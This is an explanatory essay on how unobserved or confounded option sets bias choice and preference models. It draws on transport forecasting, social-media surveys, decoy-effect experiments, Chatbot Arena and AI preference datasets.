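Medical researchers face a similar problem when doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients. Tomlinson and colleagues adapt two of medicine's standard solutions, with the option set in place of the drug.

The first, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to people who saw a set that people like them seldom see. A cat person has a 75% chance of seeing the two-pet set and a dog person a 25% chance, so each dog person who saw it gets three times the weight of a cat person who did. After weighting, the people who saw the set are one quarter cat people and three quarters dog people, like the population, and the share choosing a dog is the correct 62.5%.

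Weighting works if the analyst's data include everything that links people's tastes to the sets they see, and if everyone has some chance of seeing every set. The second condition fails if a streaming service never shows opera to certain subscribers, because the analyst then has nobody in that group who saw opera and could be given more weight.

The second solution includes people's characteristics in the model of their preferences. This can recover individual as well as average preferences, but only if those characteristics account for all the relevant differences in taste. The safer solution depends on how the option sets were formed. An analyst who has the same data as a recommendation algorithm knows what determined the sets, even if that data describes people's tastes poorly. When people find their own options by browsing, a few facts such as age and gender are unlikely to explain which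 options they considered. An analyst can also combine the two solutions, but the estimates will be noisier.

If there is no information about the people choosing, their option sets can hint at their tastes. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped an online shop's customers by what they had viewed and fitted a separate logit model to each group. These models fitted the purchases better than a conventional model that inferred groups from the purchases alone. The method helps only with predictions about customers already in the data.

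#### Commuters and hotel guests

Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of confounding in two surveys of travel in San Francisco that researchers often use to test choice models. Among commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among those who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. An extra option should not make an existing one more popular, and earlier work had treated patterns like this as evidence that the available options change people's preferences.

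The surveys' designers inferred each person's options from personal details. For example, they counted walking as an option for trips under four miles, and driving for people with a licence and a car in the household. People with different options therefore also differed in their circumstances. Before Tomlinson and colleagues accounted for these differences, a model in which the available options affect preferences fitted far better than one in which they do not. Afterwards, the advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08 for commuting and 0.36 for shopping trips). Confounding is the more likely explanation, although the commuting result does not rule out a small real effect.

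The hotel data came from searches on the travel site Expedia. Without a correction, price appeared to matter a great deal to people in the models. Weighting greatly reduced its estimated importance. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the site had already selected hotels to suit each customer, so the remaining choice was largely about price. If shown a random list, the same customers might pay more attention to location and star rating.

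That explanation is plausible, but the data contain no choices from random lists that could confirm it. The weights relied on details such as the number of adults and children in the party, which may capture only part of what determined the search results. Some apparent effects of the other hotels on the list remained after weighting, which could mean that they are genuine or that the correction is incomplete.

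Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal confounding. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated choices from known preferences and found that stronger confounding made the uncorrected models better at predicting new choices from similarly selected sets but worse at predicting choices from random ones. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data could be misled in the same way.

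Weighting might be easier to apply to comparisons of AI responses than to hotel bookings, because a developer decides which responses to pair and could record the probability of each pairing instead of estimating it afterwards. However, weighting cannot correct for pairs that had no chance of appearing. The method based on price asymmetries would be harder to transfer, because written answers have no price that varies while everything else stays the same. That method also concerns products that people fail to notice, whereas an annotator who reads both answers and misses an error in one has overlooked an attribute. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl leave open when that kind of inattention can be inferred from choices.

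### What purchase records leave out

Unlike simulations and laboratory tests, purchase records cover tens of thousands of people spending their own money, and they can show that an assumption about option sets is wrong. For example, the popularity of the $200 deductible and the asymmetric responses to Medicare premiums are hard to reconcile with the assumption that buyers consider every option.

Most of these records include only people who bought something, so a shopper who found nothing suitable and left does not appear. Aguiar and Kashaev kept households that bought cereal on three consecutive trips, and Barseghyan and colleagues kept households that bought collision cover. Even the Yale students had to pick one of the goods on the screen and could not keep the $25 instead. Without an outside option in the data, the analyst learns which product people preferred but not whether they were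 satisfied with any.

If nobody buys a product, an analyst can't tell from purchases whether nobody considered it or everyone considered it and liked something else better. Aguiar and Kashaev exclude this case by assuming that people choose each option in their set at least some of the time. For a product that does not exist yet, an analyst can only extrapolate from the attributes of existing products, as McFadden did for BART.

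Records also rarely show why an option was missing from someone's set. An insurance customer who did not choose the $250 deductible may never have received a quote for it, may have overlooked it on the form, or may have ruled it out at once. The company's files look the same in all three cases, but the customer needs a better offer in the first, clearer information in the second, and possibly nothing in the third.

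## Experiments that add or remove an option

Choices from one option set do not always predict choices from another. A direct test is to add or remove an option and compare people's new choices with the predictions of a model fitted to their original ones.

### Forecasting a railway before it opened

The opening of BART gave McFadden's team such a test. McFadden compares their forecast, which they based on journeys made before the trains ran, with journeys to work in 1975:

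| Mode | Predicted share | Actual share | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast of about 15% for BART was loosely based on a gravity model, which predicts travel between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. A gravity model has no natural way to represent a new kind of transport, but McFadden's model could represent one because it described each option by its attributes.

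Kenneth Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, explains how this worked. The data covered 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to one. The model gave each option the reward

r = constant for the option + Σ (weight × attribute).

The attributes included cost, minutes in the vehicle, minutes spent walking and the number of transfers. The researchers estimated the weights from workers' choices among the existing options. For instance, an extra minute of walking put people off as much as a fare increase equal to 2.4 minutes of their pay. To add BART, the researchers measured the same attributes for the trains, applied the same weights and put the resulting rewards into the logit formula. This step relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between driving and taking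 the bus to stay the same when BART opens.

The constant covers everything about an option that the researchers did not measure, such as comfort or safety. Nobody can estimate it for an option that nobody has used, so the researchers had to guess. They gave walking to a BART station the same constant as walking to a bus stop, and driving to a station the same constant as driving to a bus.

The guess about walking was badly wrong. The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to BART, but only 0.6% did (four people in the sample). It predicted a total BART share of 12.3%, counting people who got there on foot, by bus or by car, but the actual share was 6.8%. Train then dropped the four walkers from the sample, deleted walking to BART from everyone else's options and recalculated. The new figures match McFadden's table in every row. The forecast's famous accuracy therefore depends on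 removing, after the fact, the option that the model predicted worst. With that option included, the model was still closer than the official forecast, but it overestimated BART's share by about 80%.

Walking to BART seems to have had a drawback that walking to a bus did not. When Train fitted a model to journeys made after BART opened, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus. As a rough guide, cutting a 7.5% share to 0.6% takes a drop in reward equal to 37 extra minutes of walking per round trip. Train tested whether people minded each minute of walking to BART more than a minute of walking to a bus, perhaps because car parks surrounded many stations, and found no significant difference.

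The logit model overestimated the use of public transport by 37%. Similarity among the public transport options, as in the red bus/blue bus problem, explains only part of this error, because two models that grouped the buses and trains still overestimated use by 35% and 22%. Train suspected that faulty data on walking times to bus stops caused much of the remaining error.

A new option can look like a combination of familiar attributes but have an important attribute that no earlier option had. McFadden writes that forecasters have improved their predictions for innovative products by asking people what they would choose in carefully constructed hypothetical situations.

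### An option that no market offers

A student with a TikTok account can keep it or close it, but cannot close everyone else's at the same time. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to value that missing option. The main samples included 371 TikTok users, surveyed in July 2023, and 235 Instagram users, surveyed that August and September.

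The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They used a standard method that gives people a reason to answer honestly. A computer picks a sum at random, and a student who asked for no more than that sum deactivates and receives all of it. Someone who needs $60 gains nothing by asking for $100, and might miss an $80 offer they would have accepted. Each student answered yes-or-no questions that narrowed their price to a $20 range.

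The researchers then told the students that they would carry out a large-scale deactivation at the university if they recruited two-thirds of its students. Each student stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate after the researchers had asked all the other participants to deactivate for pay.

Finally, the students considered what they would choose if they were randomly selected to decide for everyone. They could leave things as they were or deactivate all participants' accounts, including their own. The researchers would pay the others just enough to compensate them. Students who preferred deactivation then chose between it and keeping the accounts active while receiving a sum of money. A student who turned down $40, for example, valued the deactivation at $40 or more. If the selected student went back to the platform early, the deactivation would end for everyone and that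 student would receive nothing, so no one could deactivate everyone else's accounts and keep using the platform alone.

The table shows the average payment that students required. A negative figure means that they would give up money to have the deactivation happen.

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | $55 | $47 |
| The student, after all other participants were asked to | $39 | $37 |
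| All participants, valued by users | −$24 | −$6 |
| All participants, valued by non-users | −$65 | −$39 |

With no money at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred the switch-off. The Instagram result is weaker than its average suggests, because most users wanted to keep the platform and the median user would have needed a $10 payment to give it up along with everyone else.

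The first and third rows differ because they compare using the platform with different alternatives. In Bursztyn and colleagues' framework, $55 is the value of using TikTok minus the value of being without it while others use it. −$24 is the value of using TikTok minus the value of being on a campus where nobody does. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore worth −24 − 55 = −$79 on average, compared with nobody using it. For Instagram, the figure is −$53.

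Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product that they would prefer not to exist. A learner that observed these students would correctly infer that they prefer using TikTok to quitting alone. The learner would be wrong to conclude that TikTok makes them better off, because no choice they had in the market could have shown that they preferred a campus without it.

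The second row suggests why a voluntary agreement might not last. Even after the researchers had asked everyone else to deactivate, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to deactivate too. Many students would therefore be tempted to return while others stayed away, much as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Users who said they would prefer a world without the platform also explained why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, mentioned by 76% of these users for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. But a third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. Someone who struggles to stop might want outside help even if none of their friends used the app, so the preference for a world without the platform may not depend entirely on other people using it.

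### How far to trust the TikTok result

The students who took part may have been unusually critical of social media. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who declined. The averages therefore probably overstate how much students in general want a switch-off, although the wish was common in both groups.

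The campus-wide deactivation never happened, because the researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university. They acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception by suggesting that it was likely. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of deactivation at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value it any less. Still, each student had little chance of being the one who decided for everyone, which weakened the financial reason to answer carefully.

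The price scales also differed. Students could state a negative price for the campus-wide switch-off but not for quitting alone, since anyone who wants to quit alone can do so for free. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers assumed that everyone who needed no payment to quit alone would have paid more than $200 to do so. Even then, the average price of quitting alone remained positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

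Students might also have wanted to punish large technology companies or get others off their phones. To test this, the researchers repeated the study with navigation apps. On average, students still wanted money to accept a campus-wide deactivation of those apps, but less than they wanted for giving them up alone. General hostility to technology could explain that drop, but the drop for Instagram was significantly larger.

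The results are less consistent when the missing option is a world without the platform. Among TikTok users, 33% said they would prefer such a world, while 60% preferred the campus switch-off. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without the platform and 46% preferred the switch-off. Students who favoured one option were more likely to favour the other, but a four-week break on one campus is clearly different from permanent abolition. The surveys took place during the summer holidays, when students had fewer chances to meet in person.

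The study compares how the same students valued each option. They answered the questions in a fixed order, and none of them experienced the switch-off. The results therefore show how students valued the option when it was described to them, but not how they would feel after four weeks without the platform. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) say that the size of the effect probably differs in other populations. They argue most strongly for restricting design features that increase the fear of being left out.

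### When a new option changes the choice between old ones

The BART and TikTok studies were mainly about the value of the missing option. Psychologists and marketing researchers have also studied whether an extra option changes how people choose between the original options. They usually randomly assign people to a set with or without the extra option. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large enough difference in their choices must be due to the added option. Random assignment also rules out option-set confounding, as it did in Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's laboratory test.

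In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, used apartments rated out of 10:

| Apartment | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|
| A (the target) | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| B (the competitor) | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| C (the decoy) | 6.3 | 5.0 |

A beats C on both counts, while B beats C only on location. Hardly anyone should want C, but adding it may lead more people to choose A.

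The compromise effect occurs when adding an extreme option makes a middle one more popular. Suppose a buyer is choosing between a car that gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000 and one that gets 35 and costs $35,000. If a third car that gets 36 miles per gallon and costs $42,000 becomes available, the second car is now in the middle, and it also looks like a better deal. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, but moving from the second to the third costs $7,000 for one more.

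These effects are a bigger problem for choice models than the red and blue buses, which a nested logit model can accommodate. In standard choice models, including nested logit, adding an option never makes another one more popular. Chicu and Masten (2013), in *A specification test for discrete choice models*, turn this rule into a test that requires no particular formula for rewards. They applied it to the 1896 elections to the US House of Representatives and rejected the usual models of voting. But nobody assigned candidates to voters at random, so differences between electorates might explain the violation, as differences between commuters probably did in the San Francisco data that Tomlinson and colleagues studied.

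#### Mouldy oranges and numbered gambles

Dozens of randomized experiments have found the attraction effect, but most of them described each product with two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 tests with more realistic options. Some people chose between an apple and an orange, with or without a mouldy orange as a third option. Others tasted cherry and grape drinks, with or without a watered-down grape drink.

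None of the 19 tests produced an attraction effect. The target's share rose in three tests, by at most five percentage points, and fell in 14. Some of the falls occurred because a few people chose the decoy, but the decoy may also have made the target less appealing. The share of people choosing the grape drink fell from 53% to 39% when the watered-down version was available, a difference just short of statistical significance. Frederick and colleagues also tried to replicate all five earlier studies they knew of that had found the effect with less artificial options, and failed each time.

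In one experiment, participants chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with the probabilities shown either as numbers or as shaded areas on a wheel. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507, which is clearly worse than the second gamble. When participants saw numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When they saw the wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A second experiment with smaller prizes gave similar results.

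If we ignore the few people who chose the decoy, a logit learner with β = 1 would rate the safer gamble 1.8 higher without the decoy and 0.9 higher with it when the probabilities were shown as numbers. When they were shown as wheels, the gap would be about 1.2 without the decoy and 1.0 with it. The gambles were the same in both formats, yet the format changed the estimate almost as much as the decoy did.

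Frederick and colleagues argue that numbers make comparisons easy. A buyer can calculate that each extra mile per gallon costs seven times as much with one car as with another, but can't do a similar calculation for cherry and grape flavors.

#### A larger test

Later evidence shows that the attraction effect can occur without numbers. Hasan and colleagues tested 2,293 people in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the study plan before data collection. Most participants made 12 choices from sets of three. The decoy resembled each of the two main options equally often, so without an attraction effect, participants would have chosen the target in half of their choices between those two.

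The researchers varied the order of the options, the layout of the table and whether it showed numbers or bar graphs. The target's share was significantly above half in 23 of the 24 combinations and was 54% in the other. The effect also appeared with bar graphs, but it was modest. In one of the two layouts with graphs, the target's share ranged from 54% to 61% depending on the order of the options.

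The effect was less reliable for unfamiliar stimuli. For highlighters and paper towels, which the team copied from an earlier study that had found strong effects, it was significant in 20 of the 24 combinations. For apartments, laptops and cars with new ratings, it was significant in only 11.

These results are compatible with the missing effect for fruit and drinks, because a bar graph still shows a measurable quantity. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022) found the attraction effect when people could judge visual attributes by amount, and a reversal when the attributes differed in kind. But measurable attributes do not guarantee the effect. In *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, Rath and Marupudi (2025) found it with some numerical options but not others. Hasan and colleagues also cite a study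 of tasks described by difficulty and length, in which numerical decoys slightly reduced the target's share.

Earlier research has found that the attraction and compromise effects often occur together, and that both tend to be weaker where the similarity effect is stronger. In the similarity effect, an added option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. For example, a new blue bus takes most of its riders from a red bus. Adding an option can therefore help or hurt a similar one, depending partly on whether the added option is clearly worse.

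The randomized experiments show that a decoy can change people's choices, but they don't measure how often this happens outside the laboratory. They give little reason to expect strong attraction effects when people choose between two ordinary pieces of fruit, but more reason to expect them when people compare laptops in a table. A developer could run a similar test on a reward model by randomly varying the candidate responses and checking whether the preferences learned from one set predict choices from another.

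### Letting people choose nothing

Researchers also use surveys to value products that do not exist. They describe two or more options by their attributes and ask people to choose. Some surveys require people to pick one of the products, while others include an outside option such as "I would buy neither".

Suppose a person values product A at 0, product B at 1 and buying nothing at 3. With β = 1, they choose B 73% of the time if they have to pick a product. If they can also buy nothing, they do so 84% of the time and choose B only 11% of the time. The forced choices reveal that B is better than A by 1, which is enough for a researcher who only wants to know how people trade off attributes. But the forced choices would be the same if buying nothing were worth −3, in which case almost everyone would buy something even when allowed to decline. Forecasting sales therefore requires including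 the option to buy nothing, and guidance for such surveys generally recommends it.

An outside option, such as "neither," brings back the problem of the unknown option set. Someone who declines both products in a survey may prefer something already available to them. The researcher knows which products the survey offered but not what each person would choose instead.

*Test of Choice Set Misspecification for Discrete Models of Consumer Choice*, a University of Oregon working paper by DeShazo, Cameron and Saenz, develops a test for whether a researcher has wrongly treated real substitutes as part of the general alternative of spending the money on something else. The researcher needs a list of the substitutes each person might have considered, but does not need to know which one they would have chosen.

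To see how the bias arises, suppose a survey asks whether people would visit a proposed park, which is worth 1 to everyone, while staying at home is worth 0. People with no other park nearby say yes 73% of the time. People who live near an equally good park actually have three options, although the survey lists only two, so they say yes 42% of the time.

A researcher who takes "no" to mean staying at home infers from the 42% that these people value the proposed park at −0.31, below staying at home. Adding the existing park to the denominator of the logit formula returns the estimate to 1. The first estimate is too low because it leaves out an option that people had and preferred, which is the opposite of the mistake of counting option C as available when it was not.

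The published version of the study, *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference surveys*, reports that overlooking real substitutes can noticeably bias estimates of how much people would gain from a new good. The problem is most likely when the survey lets people decline, because they can then weigh the options in the survey against real substitutes. Campbell (2026) finds a related problem in models of actual purchases. In simulations based on car-market data, the estimated response to prices depended heavily on how the analyst defined the option set, even when the model could fit the market shares perfectly.

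Randomly giving half the respondents an outside option would show whether it changes their answers. To predict purchases, a researcher must also know what people who decline the offered options would do instead. DeShazo and colleagues' method can account for existing substitutes the researcher can list, but it cannot identify someone who turned down a proposed park because they wanted a kind of park that nobody has built.

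## Preference datasets and deployed systems: what people were never shown

People who compare AI responses usually see only what language models wrote, so they are rarely shown the kinds of answer that models tend not to give. Survey researchers, by contrast, can ask people whether they would visit a park that nobody has built. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much model-written options leave out by comparing the answers that people in five countries prefer with the answers that 21 language models write. The researchers, most of them at Meta, then collected a preference dataset, Community Alignment, with more varied candidate responses.

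### A survey in five countries

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or advice on talking to one's mother, and chose one of four short answers to each. The researchers had picked three of the answers by hand to vary along one value dimension, with one at each end and a balanced one between them. The fourth was the default answer that Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B wrote without any instruction about values.

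The main analysis uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. For example, if a user mentions struggling with a loss, some people want a reply about faith, while others prefer a secular one about how healing takes time. The second dimension runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

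A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and an answer from the opposite end of the dimension 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average score of their choices. People in every country spread widely around the middle. The countries hardly differed from one another, perhaps because the prompts were not political.

### What the 41% figure measures

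The 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one that participants had seen and classified which was, for example, more secular-rational. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders to reduce the effect of position. On the hand-picked answers, whose labels the researchers knew, the judge was correct 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

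In English, nearly all the models scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. If the lowest model scores were 0.5 and 0.55, for instance, a person who scored 0.6 and 0.7 would be counted, but one who scored 0.6 and 0.3 would not. The figure is therefore the share of people whose average leanings fall on the models' side of a boundary, not the share of answers that people like.

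The main analysis also leaves out the model's default answer, which participants chose 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers had a good reason to exclude these choices, since the default usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked answers and so gave participants two options of that kind. But random choice would have produced only 25%, so a good number of people preferred the default to alternatives that expressed values more distinctly. When the researchers included these choices, scores shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial minority still leaned towards survival values. Scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced. The survey is good evidence that people's values vary more than the models' answers do, but it doesn't show that 59% of people are unhappy with those answers.

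The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. Participants were also judging answers to someone else's prompts, and might have applied different standards to answers to their own.

The newest dated model in the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is from February 2025, so the 41% figure does not cover the several generations of models that developers have released since. Researchers could rerun the comparison on current models without repeating the survey, because the human scores and the balanced answers already exist.

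### A consistent preference that leaves no trace

Annotators usually see at most four candidates. When models wrote four independent answers to the same prompt, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random, did not reliably help because it varies the wording more than the values.

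To test how such candidates affect training, Zhang and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people compared answers from 21 models, mostly on topics involving values. They consider it the most diverse open dataset before their own. They kept its prompts and made three versions of the candidates. They then used a slightly modified GPT-4o judge to simulate an annotator who always prefers the same value, and trained Llama models on its choices.

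They tried four methods. One put ten preferred answers in the prompt as examples. Another, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce preferred answers. The other two followed fine-tuning with DPO or with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the judge found the trained 70B model's answers more traditional than the original model's. A rate of 50% means no change.

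| Method | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's own answers, from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

The simulated annotator was far more consistent than any real one, yet DPO learned almost nothing from its choices among independent answers. If none of the four candidates is more traditional than the others, the judge outputs a tie and the researchers' procedure picks a winner arbitrarily.

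Varied candidates gave the highest rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values, where PRISM's own answers did better. The gains were modest for secular-rational values, with the 70B model reaching only 55% to 64%.

The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so its errors matter less than they would in a test of human values. The experiment tests only whether training can pick up a preference that is known to exist. The GRPO comparisons are less evenly matched than the others. With conventional candidates, some models began refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often had to penalise drift from the starting model more heavily.

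### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues produced the varied candidates by changing the prompt to ask the model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The prompt did not name any values, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%.

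Independent sampling would need many more answers per prompt to do as well. If 15% of four-answer sets contain a traditional answer and every prompt is equally likely to produce one, each answer has about a 4% chance of being traditional. A developer would then need 23 answers per prompt for 60% of sets to contain one. The true number is probably higher, because some prompts rarely produce a traditional answer, and few annotators would read even 23 answers to a simple question.

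The method still left 40% of sets without a traditional answer, and it relies on the model to determine what counts as diverse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. Two broad dimensions are enough to show that ordinary candidates miss something important, but not that varied candidates capture everything people care about. For example, four answers that express different values may all have the same length and format.

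Community Alignment applies the method to human annotators. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The first turn of each conversation offers three varied answers and a default, and later turns offer four varied ones. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about a single set of answers. The annotators were not a cross-section of the public, because they all had to know some English, many had degrees, and 69% of those in India were men.

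### When both answers are bad

Chatbot Arena gives voters an outside option, since they can say that both answers are bad instead of choosing one or declaring a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, of which 17.0% called both answers bad and 18.7% declared a tie. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller site that ran for four days at a conference and online, 129 of 1,291 counted votes, or 10%, were "both are bad". The models and voters were different, so the lower figure is not evidence of a trend.

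A Bradley–Terry ranking has no natural way to represent a vote that rejects both answers. Early scoring code, which a user quoted in the forum discussion *Human level representation?*, counts it as a tie and gives each model half a win. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes, B wins 20 and voters reject both answers in the other 20. Counting only the 80 decisive votes, A has a 75% win rate and a reward gap of 1.10. With half-wins, A's rate falls to 70% and the gap to 0.85. The scores would be the same if voters had found both answers excellent in those 20 cases, so the ranking doesn't show that they were dissatisfied.

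*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether draws are informative about models. Draws made up 30% to 40% of votes in three arena datasets. Ratings predicted later votes slightly better when they were not updated after draws, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms depending on the rating system. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts but had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. The analysis puts all draws in one category, so it cannot show whether "both are bad" votes behave differently from ties.

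Those votes do carry information, but their meaning changes over time. Chen and colleagues found that within pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase also appeared when the researchers followed the same voter identifiers over time, and it persisted after they controlled for prompt type. Meanwhile, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change in 2024.

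The models on the site improved greatly over the period, yet "both are bad" votes were about as common at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). Either voters expected more or they noticed more flaws, and in both cases they judged the answers against a standard that changed over time. A developer who used the rate of these votes to track unmet needs would have seen no progress.

The conversations in which users rejected both answers may be more useful than the rate at which they did so. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that users can continue a conversation after voting. If they rejected both answers, each of the next two models receives one of the rejected answers as context. LMArena's release of 140,000 conversations includes the full text, so researchers could read what people asked for next.

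### Uneven exposure in Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models and found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. The highest daily sampling rate for models from Google or OpenAI was 34%, about ten times the highest for Allen AI, a non-profit developer. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data.

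Uneven exposure alone need not bias a Bradley–Terry score, but it can when preferences differ or the prompts change. Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had been removed from Arena without notice, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models. If a model is removed before users start asking harder questions, its votes come only from the easier ones, and the ranking combines them with newer votes as if the questions had not changed. Xing's analysis of Arena votes suggests that the resulting distortions in the ranking are usually small.

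Companies whose models appear often in Arena also collect more examples of what its voters like, and can train on them to win more votes. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from Arena prompts.

The best-known criticism in the paper is about private testing. Meta tested 27 variants privately before releasing Llama 4, and companies could withhold the scores of variants they did not release. When scores are noisy, the highest one is partly due to luck. If 20 variants were equally good, the top scorer would on average score about 1.9 standard errors above its true level.

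In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes the size of this effect, objecting that a plot showing gains of 100 points did not use Arena data. It also puts the share for open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. The disagreement over shares is largely about definitions, since Singh and colleagues reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that share only their weights, or 38.6% together. The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply avoided the question of selective reporting. According to The Decoder, LMArena did say it was reviewing fairer ways to choose which models users see. Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, but the sampling rates and removals are documented.

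### Recommendations that shape their own data

A streaming service shows people what it predicts they will like, then learns from their clicks. If it underrates a film, it shows the film to few people and gets few clicks that could correct the mistake. If it rates a film highly for certain viewers, most of the film's clicks come from them.

*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that confounding can mislead a company even when it has recorded everything that determined its recommendations. This happens when a new model ignores information that the old one used.

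Suppose half of a service's subscribers love opera and click on it 60% of the time, while the others click on it 10% of the time. Everyone clicks on comedy 45% of the time. The old system uses data on people's tastes, so 90% of its opera recommendations go to opera lovers, and opera's overall click rate is 55%. Engineers then build a simpler model without that data. Because opera's recorded click rate is 55% and comedy's is 45%, the new model recommends opera to everybody, and opera's click rate drops to 35%.

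Merkov and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo simulated a similar sequence with ten possible recommendations and 400,000 samples. Performance fell on the day the simpler model took over and recovered the next day. By then the recommendations no longer depended on the information that model ignored, so the new clicks were representative. In the opera example, the service would discover the 35% rate by recommending opera to everyone.

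The damage can last longer if a company runs the old and new systems side by side and trains both on their combined clicks, because the old system still selects its audience and the simpler model still misinterprets the results. Training each system on its own clicks solves the problem but leaves less data for both.

Choosing some recommendations at random avoids the bias. If the service picked randomly from ten items for 5% of 400,000 recommendations, each item would be shown about 2,000 times this way. The service could then estimate opera's 35% click rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. The drawback is that some people would see poor recommendations.

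Tomlinson and colleagues' weighting methods also depend on this kind of variation. Merkov and colleagues used simulations, so their results do not measure how much real services lose. Even a system that showed items entirely at random would reveal preferences only among the items in its catalogue.

### Choosing candidates for comparison

Developers of language models have more freedom because they can generate new options. In a common design called best-of-N, a model writes N responses, a judge or annotator picks the best, and the developer pairs it with either the worst of the rest or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a reward model learns from such pairs.

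They assume that everyone shares one ranking and that the best response always wins. Let F be the share of the pool that a response matches or beats. If the developer draws the losing response separately from the pool, and no single response makes up much of that pool, their result simplifies to

learned reward = (N − 1) ln F + a constant.

The rewards rank the responses correctly, but the gaps between them depend on the pool. With N = 2, a response at the 90th percentile gets a reward 0.59 higher than one at the 50th. With N = 8, the gap is 4.1. Adding responses that fall between the two also widens the gap, even though nobody's opinion of either has changed. If enough are added to put the better response at the 94th percentile and the other at the 30th, the gap at N = 2 becomes 1.14.

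Larger gaps make each label more informative, but a large N yields few comparisons within the middle of the pool. When the developer pairs the best of N responses with the worst, both come from the middle half of the pool 25% of the time at N = 2 and only 0.4% of the time at N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main constraint. They also suggest adding responses that fall between those it is most important for the reward model to distinguish.

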